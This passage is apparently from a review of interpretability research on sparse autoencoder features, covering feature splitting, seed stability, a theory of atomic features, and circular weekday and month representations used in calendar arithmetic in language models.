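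Features whose nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to help, and closer ones tended to hurt. By that rule, 657 of the 1,536 features (43%) in one dictionary were new relative to the 768-feature one. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure". On texts where it is active, the smaller SAE's squared error goes up by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. So the smaller dictionary had no adequate way to represent the phrase, even by combining features.

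The remaining features mostly described the same information more sparsely. Leask and colleagues could substitute groups of them for their counterparts in the smaller dictionary. Some resembled several of the smaller dictionary's features at once, as Till's argument predicts. Widening a dictionary thus both captures new information and describes existing information more sparsely, and a count of features does not separate the two effects.

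A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. One meta-SAE rebuilt each of the 49,152 directions in a wide dictionary from a dictionary of 2,304, using about four entries per direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The last component looks like another case of a first-letter feature being absorbed into a more specific one. Given only the descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The components also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries, which is good evidence that wide dictionaries reuse the directions found by narrow ones.

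It is less clear whether this shows that the *model* builds its representation of Einstein out of parts. The meta-SAE accounts for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest could include something specific to Einstein. The meta-SAE also has its own sparsity constraint, which favors combinations that increase sparsity, as the original SAE's does. Finally, Bricken and colleagues suspect that related features point in similar directions because they have similar effects on the output. If so, a meta-SAE would find shared components even if the model did not assemble the features from them.

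### Different seeds, different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one, maximising overall similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

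Separate training runs shared only 30% of their features for SAEs with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% for SAEs with about 32,000 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were intelligible, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single training run therefore misses features that a researcher would want to see.

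Overlap depends heavily on the settings. It fell as Paulo and Belrose widened the dictionary or allowed more active features, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones, and earlier studies of narrower L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in common. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of what the model uses.

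Disagreement between runs could mean that there is no fixed set of atomic features, or that there is one and training repeatedly fails to find it. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the second explanation. The researchers generated artificial vectors from known features, so they could check the learned features against the true ones. The directions learned by a TopK SAE had an average cosine similarity with the true directions of 0.98 when there were about 3,000 true features, but only 0.18 when there were about 12,000. The researchers traced part of the problem to the encoder, which estimates all the feature strengths in a single step. When they replaced it with a procedure that optimises the strengths separately for each vector, they recovered nearly all the true features in all 16 of their artificial settings.

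On real vision and language models, this made the dictionaries 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average of six kinds of SAE, so some of the instability comes from the tool. But every run could still learn the same absorbed features. The artificial features in this experiment occurred independently of one another, so it did not test whether the method recovers features from the hierarchies that cause absorption.

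The features that change from run to run also seem to matter less individually. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. Stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction and predictive performance, while unstable ones had weak individual effects and mostly responded to rare surface forms. Yet groups of unstable features covered the same low-dimensional regions of activation space in different runs. For example, features from two SAEs may span the same plane but point in different directions within it. One would also expect this if the model's own structure there were a curved manifold.

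### A theory with atomic features

Kenny Peng, the first author of the position paper on discovering unknown concepts, returned to the subject with a mathematical defence of atomic features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis. Their postulate is that a fixed dictionary A and a list of strengths z(x) exist such that, for every input x,

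f(x) = A z(x)

Here f(x) is the model's vector, the columns of A are M directions of length one, and z(x) has at most K positive entries and no negative ones. M can be far larger than the number of dimensions. The directions must be distinct enough that ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ > 0 and every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries, so two different sparse descriptions cannot produce the same vector.

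The uniqueness theorem applies if such a dictionary exists and the inputs cover all the combinations of features with sufficiently varied strengths. No other dictionary meeting the same distinctness condition can then rebuild every vector exactly while using fewer features per input. One with fewer entries in total must use at least twice as many features on some inputs. The researchers checked their results in Lean, a language for verifying proofs by computer.

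The varied strengths rule out a combined "French legal text" feature, because each such direction covers only one proportion of French to law, and no finite collection of them covers every proportion. The distinctness condition also helps rule it out. In the example from the first section, 3 × French + 4 × law − 5 × combined = 0, so a dictionary that contains all three fails the condition. Till was worried about this sort of padded dictionary, and nothing in ordinary SAE training prevents it.

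The uniqueness of a complete, exact dictionary would be of limited use on its own, because real SAEs are too small to be complete and are only approximate. The second main result, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers dictionaries with fewer than M entries. A well-trained dictionary of this kind, with the right number of active features, still recovers the atomic features that are most common in its training data, and a larger one recovers those and more. An atomic feature is guaranteed to be recovered if its frequency exceeds, by some constant factor, the combined frequency of all the features beyond the dictionary's capacity.

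The guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, which is one plausible distribution, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the width. Ignoring constants, that is 64 features out of 4,096. In simulations, the researchers recovered a much larger share.

From the recovery principle they derive three predictions:

1. Many features of a small SAE should reappear in every larger SAE trained on the same data.
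2. SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both.
3. A large enough SAE should contain general features and their specific versions side by side, so a general feature lost to splitting should eventually come back.

The third prediction conflicts with the idea that features only get more specific as dictionaries get wider. Peng and colleagues explain it with a general feature for pets and specific ones for dogs and cats. If the SAE has one entry for all three, it learns a blurred "pet" feature. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and neither fires on all pets. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately, so on this account splitting happens at intermediate dictionary sizes and can disappear at larger ones.

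Under an L1 penalty this would not be enough, because "lion" costs 2 as two features and 1.41 as one at any width. The theory instead fixes a maximum number of active features, as TopK does, and puts no price on their strengths. If the limit is generous enough for both features, the absorbed version saves nothing. It may also fail to fit. Writing the strengths of the two directions as s and t, the absorbed description of "lion" is

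s a + t b = (s − t) a + t (a + b)

and since strengths cannot be negative, it works only if s is never smaller than t. Peng and colleagues assume that the specific feature is sometimes the stronger of the two, which rules out full absorption. Whether the features in real models behave this way is an empirical question.

### Testing the predictions

Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs at nine widths, from 512 to 131,072, on vectors from two text-embedding models, one in the Gemini family and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. The training data came from 90 million texts. They counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

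In the 4,096-entry dictionaries, 73% of features for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When the researchers instead matched features by the inputs they fire on, the figures were 60% and 66%. The larger dictionaries kept about as many broad features as the smaller ones and added a long tail of fine-grained features. By contrast, when k-means sorted the same vectors into a chosen number of clusters, the clusters got smaller as their number grew.

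To test the second prediction, the team trained dictionaries with 16,384 entries on five different selections of the data, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of features matched between pairs of dictionaries. The team also tried principal component analysis, an older method that finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation. Its median match rate was 1% and its rate never exceeded 15%, so similarity between the datasets can't easily explain the SAEs' agreement.

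For the third, they used known hierarchies: word prefixes, places and biological species. On average, features at every level were easiest to find at the two largest widths. Some general features also disappeared and came back. The table shows, for each two-letter beginning, the share of words that activated the best "starts with a" feature in the Gemini dictionaries.

| Dictionary width | ab- | ah- | ap- | as- |
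|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, three other features had replaced the general "a" feature on most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as", and each one's direction included part of the general "a" direction. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern with "short".

However, the general feature may have returned because of a looser sparsity limit rather than greater width. The SAEs in the table were allowed 32 active features per text at the two smaller widths and 128 at the largest. When Peng and colleagues gave the narrower SAEs the looser limit as well, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from forcing the description to be too sparse. On this point, the defence of atomic features is consistent with Till's view that the general feature was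 available in the vectors all along and the SAE's settings hid it. The disagreement is over whether better settings can recover it. Chanin and colleagues thought that changing the width or sparsity would not be enough, but they had tested different models, and only up to a width of 65,000.

The persistence figures also depend on a looser matching threshold than they suggest. A cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. In the "lion" example, the absorbed direction c has a similarity of 0.707 with the pure direction b, so the two would count as the same feature. A match at this threshold shows that two dictionaries contain something related, but not that either has isolated an atomic feature. Even with the same threshold, only 30% to 42% of features matched across Paulo and Belrose's seeds.

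The two sets of results may not conflict much. Peng and colleagues found that common features were the most likely to persist, and in Paulo and Belrose's experiment the features that fired least often tended to have no counterpart. If a wide dictionary consists mostly of rare features, its common features can be stable even though most of its features are not. Firing frequency does not fully explain Paulo and Belrose's results, though, since a fair number of their unmatched features fired often.

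The tests used text-embedding models, which limits how far their results apply to the earlier cases. A text-embedding model turns a whole passage into one vector for search and comparison. The SAEs in the spelling and base64 studies worked on the activation vectors of single tokens inside a model that predicts the next token. Those vectors may contain features that are useful only for that prediction, such as a dedicated feature for "the" in physics, which a summary of a whole passage is unlikely to need. An embedding is also the model's final output, with no later layers to process it, so researchers cannot test its features by steering. The tests can therefore provide evidence about whether a stable dictionary exists for embeddings, but not about whether a language model computes with its entries. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory on residual streams next.

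## How circles of weekdays and months were found

In the theory of Peng and colleagues, as in an SAE, every unit is a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for units that need two or more dimensions. They grouped SAE features that point in similar directions and examined the activations each group could reconstruct. In GPT-2 small, the reconstructions from one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle. Another group represented the months, and a third represented the years of the twentieth century.

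### Earlier circles in small networks

Researchers had already found circles in networks trained only on modular addition, where totals wrap around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to add numbers that wrap at 53. Networks like this often memorise their training examples first and learn to handle new ones only much later, a delay called grokking. A plot of the network's vectors for the 53 numbers showed no structure while it was still memorising, but showed a circle by the time it got every new sum right.

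Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network does with its circles. Theirs added numbers that wrap at 113. It places each number a at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/113, and combines the points for a and b using two identities from trigonometry:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

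sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

The result is the point for a + b, so the network adds numbers by adding angles. Each candidate answer c gets a score of cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct. The network does this for five frequencies w at once and sums the scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed those five frequencies, performance fell to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

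This method later became known as the clock algorithm. Different training settings led networks to different mechanisms for the same task, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts. The frequencies a network ends up with depend on its random starting weights, according to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026).

A circle is obviously useful in a network that only does wrap-around addition, but it was less clear that a model trained on ordinary text would have one. Engels and colleagues list some earlier hints. Adam Yedidia had found that GPT-2's vectors for token positions form a helix, which looks like a circle from one end. Other researchers had found a U-shape in its vectors for the numbers from 0 to 100, but it played no causal role in the task they studied. Bricken and colleagues had speculated about manifolds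 but had not found one in a language model.

### When a feature needs more than one dimension

Anyone can plot two unrelated features on two axes, so a picture in a plane doesn't show that a model has a two-dimensional unit. Engels and colleagues needed a definition that excludes such pairs. Their multi-dimensional feature is a function f that gives a list of numbers for each input on which it is active. They call f reducible if some rotation and shift divides it into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

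- The parts are independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). In this case f is separable.
- A share w of the cases has b fixed at zero, so that p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b), and the two terms never overlap. In this case f is a mixture.

Here p is the probability of each combination of values when f is active, and δ(b) puts all the probability at b = 0. The paper's example of a separable feature is the latitude and longitude of places, assuming the two are independent. Its example of a mixture is dog breeds. If each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time, terriers lie along one line and poodles along another. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can make it separable or a mixture.

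Points spread evenly around a unit circle are irreducible. If a point's horizontal coordinate is 0.6, its vertical coordinate must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the two aren't independent. Rotating the axes doesn't make them independent, because a circle looks the same from every angle. The points also aren't a mixture in which one part lies along a line, since a straight line meets a circle in at most two points.

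Real activation vectors are too noisy for exact conditions, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores. The first is the separability index:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

I(a; b) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other. The minimum is over all rotations. For points in a plane, they tried 1,000 angles and kept the lowest value. If S is near zero, some choice of axes makes the two parts nearly independent.

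The second score is the mixture index:

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

M is the largest share of the points that a thin, straight band can contain, taken over all directions v and offsets c. The band's half-width is ε times the points' typical distance from its centre line, and Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1. A good candidate for an irreducible feature has a high S and a low M.

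Neither score has a natural cut-off. On artificial data, Engels and colleagues took an M of 18% to mean that a feature was probably not a mixture, and 26% to mean that it probably was. Points spread evenly around a perfect circle score about 22%, because a band just inside the edge contains a long arc. Seven isolated points at equal spacing score 29%, because a line can pass through two of them. A strict reading of the definition counts those seven points as a mixture. A week of seven separate points is therefore a borderline case, and it would help to know whether the model also uses the space between them.

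In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah suggests testing whether a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would be some evidence for one continuous feature instead of seven that occur in similar contexts. Olah was responding to an early version of the Engels study, which had prompted an argument about whether a circle refutes the linear representation hypothesis. The hypothesis combined the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they add and scale like vectors. A circle contradicts only the first claim. Olah cares more about the second, because without it researchers would have to rethink how to read a network's weights.

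Engels and colleagues agree, and their own hypothesis keeps the sum. An activation vector becomes

x(t) = Σ V_i f_i(t)

where the columns of the matrix V_i span a small subspace for feature i, and different subspaces are nearly perpendicular. A one-dimensional feature is the special case in which V_i has one column. They prove that the number of subspaces that fit can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions in the layer. However, the number they can guarantee falls steeply as each feature takes up more dimensions.

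### What an SAE does with a circle

A dictionary entry adds a non-negative amount of one fixed direction, so a single entry can only reconstruct points along a ray. Reconstructing a circle takes at least three entries, or two and a baseline that shifts the circle off-centre. Engels and colleagues saw the two-entry solution when they trained a tiny SAE on points from a circle, and both entries had to fire on every point. When they allowed ten entries, the entries' directions spread out around the circle and only some entries fired on each point.

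The sparsity penalty explains why the directions spread around the circle. The L1 penalty for a point is lowest when a direction points straight at it, and for a point at distance 1 from the centre, that minimum is 1. For a point halfway between two directions, the penalty is 1/cos(Δ/2), where Δ is the angle between them. The worst case is 1.41 with four directions at right angles and 1.05 with ten directions 36 degrees apart. More directions mean a lower penalty, so an SAE with spare entries will keep adding them. No particular set of directions is correct, because if the points are spread evenly around the circle, rotating every direction by ten degrees works just as well.

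In tests on artificial shapes, the interpretability company Goodfire found that one way an SAE could represent a curved surface was to cover it with features that each pointed to a single spot. For weekdays, this would mean a handful of features that a reader would reasonably label "Monday" or "Thursday". The circle lies in how the features combine, so someone who read them one at a time would not see it. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* compares single features to the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant.

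### Grouping features and rebuilding from one group

If an SAE covers a circle with many neighbouring directions, those directions should be more similar to one another than to the rest of the dictionary. Engels and colleagues used this to search for circles without naming a concept:

1. Compare feature directions by cosine similarity, and group the ones that are close.
2. Run the SAE on a large set of activation vectors, and rebuild each vector using only the features in one group. Skip any vector on which none of them fires.
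3. Find the principal components of the rebuilt vectors, their directions of greatest variation. Plot these in pairs and look for shapes, or compute S and M.

The second step, rebuilding the activation vectors from one group of features, matters because a vector for "Tuesday" also contains information about the sentence, the topic and other things. Rebuilding removes what the other features represent. Plotting the feature directions themselves is simpler but less revealing. A researcher who tried this on GPT-2's weekday features reported, in the comments on Apollo Research's June 2024 post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, that the days were in the right order but that this was much harder to see. Each feature also tended to fire on several days, with different strengths, and only the rebuilt vectors include those strengths.

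Engels and colleagues first tried the procedure on artificial data with two circles in separate planes of a ten-dimensional space. The features fell into two groups that matched the planes, and the rebuilt points reproduced both circles almost exactly. The test was easy because the planes were perpendicular and the data contained nothing besides the circles.

They then applied it to two language models:

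| | GPT-2 small | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 7 | 8 |
| Features in the SAE | about 25,000 | 65,536 |
| Groups | 1,000 | about 2,700 |
| Groups the researchers inspected | about 500 | about 2,000 |
| Circles | weekdays, months, years of the twentieth century | weekdays, months |

The researchers grouped GPT-2's features with spectral clustering, a standard algorithm that sorts items into a chosen number of groups. Mistral's dictionary was too big for this method, so they linked each feature to its two nearest neighbours, cut every link with a similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected piece as a group. The weekday group appeared across a fair range of cut-offs. A very low cut-off merged all the features into one group, and a very high one left each feature on its own.

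### The circles in GPT-2 and Mistral

The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked how strongly the group was active, which also set a point's distance from the centre, so the whole shape is closer to a cone than a circle. This fits Olah's description of a linear feature manifold, in which changing the strength moves a vector along a ray and changing the meaning moves it to a different ray.

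Mistral's circles also included "weekend," which fell between Saturday and Sunday, and the seasons, which fell among the months, with "winter" between December and January.

The calendar order of the points, especially for the months, is good evidence that the circles are not chance patterns, a few of which should be expected among thousands of plots. Seven points can go around a circle in 360 different orders, ignoring the starting point and direction, so a random arrangement of weekdays would be correct once in 360 tries. For twelve months, the chance is about one in 20 million. The same two circles also appeared in both models. This evidence doesn't rule out a more ordinary cause than the model representing a calendar, such as neighbouring months occurring in similar texts.

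The evidence for the circle of years is weaker. Weekdays and months repeat, but 1999 is next to 1900 only if the model represents the year within the century but not the century. Engels and colleagues don't explain why the years should form a circle. They found this circle only in GPT-2, and their later experiments on whether models use the circles cover only weekdays and months.

The researchers noticed all three GPT-2 circles by eye and scored them afterwards. They computed S and M for each group in up to four planes, averaged the results, and ranked the groups by S × (1 − M). Out of 1,000 groups, weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Inspecting the top 30 groups, rather than 500, would therefore have been enough to find all three. But another reasonable way of combining the two scores put weekdays 8th, years 12th and months 105th. The scores can narrow a search, but a person still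 has to recognise the circles, because a high score does not guarantee an interpretable shape. The groups near the top included one for the word "such" and one for "B".

### Why so few other shapes appeared

Engels and colleagues had expected to find a larger number of interesting groups. In the comments on the Apollo Research post, one of them listed twelve GPT-2 groups that might have interesting structure. Apart from the circles, these were mostly simple scales or contrasts, such as numbers ordered by size, "up" versus "down", and Republican versus Democrat. Of the roughly 2,000 Mistral groups, only weekdays and months seemed clearly interesting.

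The researchers offer four possible explanations for finding so few multi-dimensional features. They may have failed to interpret some of the high-scoring groups. Most multi-dimensional features may need more than two dimensions. The grouping may have missed some of these features. There may also not be many to find.

The second explanation is hard to test by looking at plots. A person sees two dimensions at a time, and evenly covered spheres and higher-dimensional surfaces look like filled discs or blobs when flattened onto a plane. The Apollo Research post calls this a streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Circles are the easiest shape to see, and work on modular addition had primed researchers to spot them. Apollo Research concludes that important structure in the arrangement of features is probably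 common, and that circles are the part people have noticed so far. One commenter replied that a circle is essentially the only non-trivial way to represent wrap-around addition, so circles should keep appearing even if nobody is primed to see them. That is a good reason to expect circles, but it leaves open how many other shapes there are.

The grouping step can miss circles. In Mistral, two features stayed linked only if their cosine similarity was at least 0.5, which means they were within 60 degrees of each other. If an SAE covered a flat circle with five evenly spaced features, neighboring features would be 72 degrees apart, so every link between them would break and the circle would never be plotted. The weekday directions probably cleared the threshold partly because they share the component for overall strength. Rare concepts are the most likely to have too few features to form a group.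 For GPT-2, the researchers also plotted only the 500 groups whose features were most alike, so they never looked at the other half of the groups.

The fourth explanation has some theoretical support. If the guaranteed number of subspaces is close to the true maximum, each extra dimension uses much of a layer's capacity, and training would strongly favor representing concepts in as few dimensions as possible. This remains a conjecture, because the gap between the guaranteed number and the known upper limit is exponentially large.

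### How unanticipated the circles were

The researchers were looking for multi-dimensional features and had designed both the grouping and the scores to find them, but they did not specify a subject such as weekdays. They also knew what a circle would look like. Michaud and Max Tegmark, who worked on the Engels study, had co-written the 2022 study with Liu, and the artificial data for testing the method consisted of circles.

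The arrangement of the weekday and month features was surprising, although a language model would be expected to distinguish Monday from Tuesday. Apollo Research says the interesting part is that the weekday features are in order, rather than that they resemble one another or share a plane. In the simplest version of superposition, features are only as close together as lack of space forces them to be, so their exact positions shouldn't carry any meaning. A commenter objected that the correlations between features are enough to fix the whole arrangement, apart from an overall rotation. On that view, a circle of months might reflect which months occur in similar contexts, like the circle of one-directional features in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. An ordered circle is therefore strong evidence that the arrangement means something, but weaker evidence that the model has a single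 two-dimensional unit for the week.

Researchers can find the weekday circle without an SAE once they think to look for it. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral and Llama 3 8B short problems about days and months, took the activation vectors at the day or month, and found circles in the first two principal components at many layers. This search requires only a list of the seven days or twelve months. The SAE let them find the weekdays without choosing them in advance, because they could sort its dictionary into groups that a few people could look through.

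Engels and colleagues then moved vectors around the circle to test whether the model relies on it. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) later re-examined what the gaps between the days contain in ordinary text.

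## What the weekday circle does in the model

A model could keep the days in order without relying on that order. To test whether the circle matters, Engels and colleagues gave language models calendar arithmetic problems and moved the day or month to another point on the circle partway through the calculation, and the answers shifted to match. Studies published in 2026 found a narrower role for the circle. It represents the day or month that a question starts from, but at least one model does the addition elsewhere, and the points between the days don't seem to represent anything.

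### Moving the day and watching the answer

Each prompt began with a few words of introduction and ended with a phrase such as "Two days from Monday is" or "Four months from January is". Seven days with durations of one to seven gave 49 weekday prompts, and twelve months with durations of one to twelve gave 144 month prompts.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
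| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 can't do either task even though it has both circles. The two larger models could do calendar sums but failed at the same arithmetic written without days or months, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

Engels and colleagues then intervened on Mistral and Llama at the token for the day or month:

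1. They collected the activation vectors at that token and kept the top five principal components.
2. They trained a linear map, which they call a circular probe, from those five numbers to the point (cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7), where a is the number of the day. For months, the 7 becomes a 12.
3. They replaced the point for, say, Monday with the point for Thursday, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts.
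4. They let the model finish and compared the logit of the original answer with the logit of the answer for the new day.

In effect, the third step builds the vector

x* = x̄ + V(c′ − c̄)

where x̄ is the average vector, c̄ is its position in the plane, c′ is the new point on the circle, and V maps the plane back into activation space. Nothing in x* comes from a prompt about Thursday. If the answer changes as predicted, the model can read a day from an idealised circle.

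In the early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the new day. It usually worked better than replacing only the five principal components. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt. The researchers also moved the point inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and concluded that the model reads the day from the angle.

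The researchers averaged everything outside the plane because the model might otherwise recover the original day from a backup copy elsewhere in the vector. With the rest averaged out, the experiment shows that the circle is enough to specify the day, but not that the model normally uses nothing else.

### The SAE's plane against a trained probe

The researchers trained the circular probe on the task's own prompts and labels, so it is a targeted search. They also intervened on the plane they had found earlier by grouping SAE features for layer 8 of Mistral. They scored each intervention as the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, so a more negative score means a stronger intervention. At layer 8, the SAE's plane scored −2.01 and the trained probe scored −2.58.

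The order reversed when both were applied at layer 6 without retraining. The SAE's plane scored −2.32, while the probe scored 0.029. One would expect a score near zero if the intervention removed the original day without substituting a new one.

One plausible explanation is that the probe overfitted to 49 similar prompts at one layer. The SAE had to reconstruct weekdays in many contexts, so its plane may lie closer to the directions the model uses across layers. Engels and colleagues call the result intriguing evidence that the SAE finds truer, or at least more robust, features than the probe. The comparison is small, covering one model and one task, and they still needed the day labels to fit a circle within the SAE's plane. Even so, it is a rare case in which structure found by an unguided search held up better than a probe trained for the purpose.

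### Six plus August is fourteen

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and later converting 14 into February. It does not rotate August's point half a turn around the circle of months, which would also give February. Small networks trained only on modular addition do something close to this rotation with the clock algorithm.

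The tests covered months, weekdays and hours on the 24-hour clock, along with plain sums of numbers up to 100. When the duration was no longer than one cycle, the model got 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions right. Most of its errors came on questions where the answer had to wrap around, such as two months after December.

To follow the calculation, the researchers trained a small subspace of the residual stream for each quantity: the starting month, the duration and the answer. They trained each subspace so that patching it from one prompt into another would change the answer predictably. For example, patching the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, they could patch the starting month or the duration separately with more than 95% success.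 Just after the MLP, patching the starting month worked far less often, but they could now patch the answer. They saw much the same pattern for plain sums, so they tried patching between the two kinds of task.

Patching from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February", whatever the question was. For months, patching worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without it. For weekdays and hours, it worked at least 40% of the time.

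Patching in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, made the model answer 14 (8 + 6). Questions whose sums are 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but when patched they produced 3 and 15. A calendar circle couldn't do this, because both sums fall on the same point. Over 60% of these patches gave the predicted number, counting cases where the model added 100, as in 114 instead of 14. None made the model answer with a month.

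To find the month twenty months after October, the model should add 10 and 20 to get 30, then convert 30 to June. On month questions the model got wrong, patching still recovered the correct sum 63% of the time, so the model can evidently do the addition and then fail to convert the result.

These cross-task patches are stronger evidence than each subspace's success on its own task. A subspace trained to make a patch work might succeed through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. But the researchers trained the subspaces separately for each task, and that training didn't reward any subspace for making the model answer a month question with 14.

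### Circles of two, five and ten

To do the addition, the model represents a number n by its angle on several circles at once. The circle with period T places n at 360n/T degrees. The periods that Feucht and colleagues could recover were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers rather than the calendar. On the circle with period 10, the number 2 sits at 72 degrees and 14 at 144 degrees, whereas on a circle of twelve months both would sit at 60 degrees.

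The model does most of this addition with 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. They fall into clusters, one for each period, and each cluster's combined output gives the sum's angle on that period's circle. Setting the 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other MLP neurons to zero cut it only to 86%. The neurons that mattered for months, weekdays and hours were all among the 28, except for one neuron for hours.

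Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Removing just those two moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours. This helps explain why the model uses short periods. A circle of period 100 can in principle distinguish any two sums below 100, but adjacent numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. On a circle of period 2, they are on opposite sides.

The researchers also trained probes for these circles only on plain sums and used them to steer calendar questions. Steering "four months after March" from 7 to 6, for example, should change the answer from July to June. This worked only after they made the features ten times stronger than normal, which suggests the features may not control the answer by themselves.

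### What the circle contributes to the sum

The interventions on the weekday circle and the base-10 account concern different stages of the calculation. Engels and colleagues changed the vector at the day or month token, before the model had copied that information to the end of the prompt. Changing August to October there changes an input to the sum, so the answer changes whatever method the model uses to add.

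Feucht and colleagues looked for the calendar circle at the last token, where the model does the addition. They found a circle for the starting day or month at its own token throughout the network, but at the last token they could not reliably find one for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the sum. So Llama uses the calendar circle to represent the input and later the output, but it does not compute the sum by rotating around the circle. Engels and colleagues' claim that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks was too strong for this model, though it holds for specifying the starting day.

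Other models may do this differently. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B and only forward steps, and they left open how the model turns 14 into February. Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, found somewhat different results in Qwen2.5-7B. They used steps of one or two places in either direction around cycles such as weekdays, months, musical notes and the files of a chessboard. Seven of their nine tasks passed their tests for the model's accuracy, a circle and a working set of neurons. The sets for different tasks shared few neurons, with a median overlap between pairs of 12% of the neurons in either set. This is hard to reconcile with one small adding module for all tasks, although they chose neurons by a different method from Feucht and colleagues.

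Desai and Pendharkar then disabled neurons during one task and filled in their activity from another. When the other task used the same step, such as two places forward, this restored more of the lost performance than when it used a different step, a difference of about 65% of the loss. Both versions of the test drew on tasks with clean circles, so the transplant's success depended on whether the activity carried the right operation, not on whether the task had a circle.

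### Whether anything lies between Tuesday and Wednesday

Engels and colleagues tested whether times of day fall between the days on the circle, in a test much like Olah's "midnight on Tuesday". In Mistral, "very early on Monday" fell slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) also seemed to support a continuous circle. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer-28 activation vectors for all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities, which also formed a loop because the model gives most of the probability to the right day and much of the rest to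 the days next to it. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.89 when the researchers used straight-line distances between the activation vectors instead.

The researchers then steered from one day to another in 50 small steps. Probability passed steadily through Tuesday and Wednesday when they followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, but tended to jump between days that are not neighbours when they followed a straight line through the middle of the circle. The straight path also took the outputs further from anything the model produces without steering, nearly three times as far for weekdays. The researchers also worked backwards from a smooth sequence of outputs, searching for activation vectors that would produce it. The paths they recovered followed the curve better than a straight line did.

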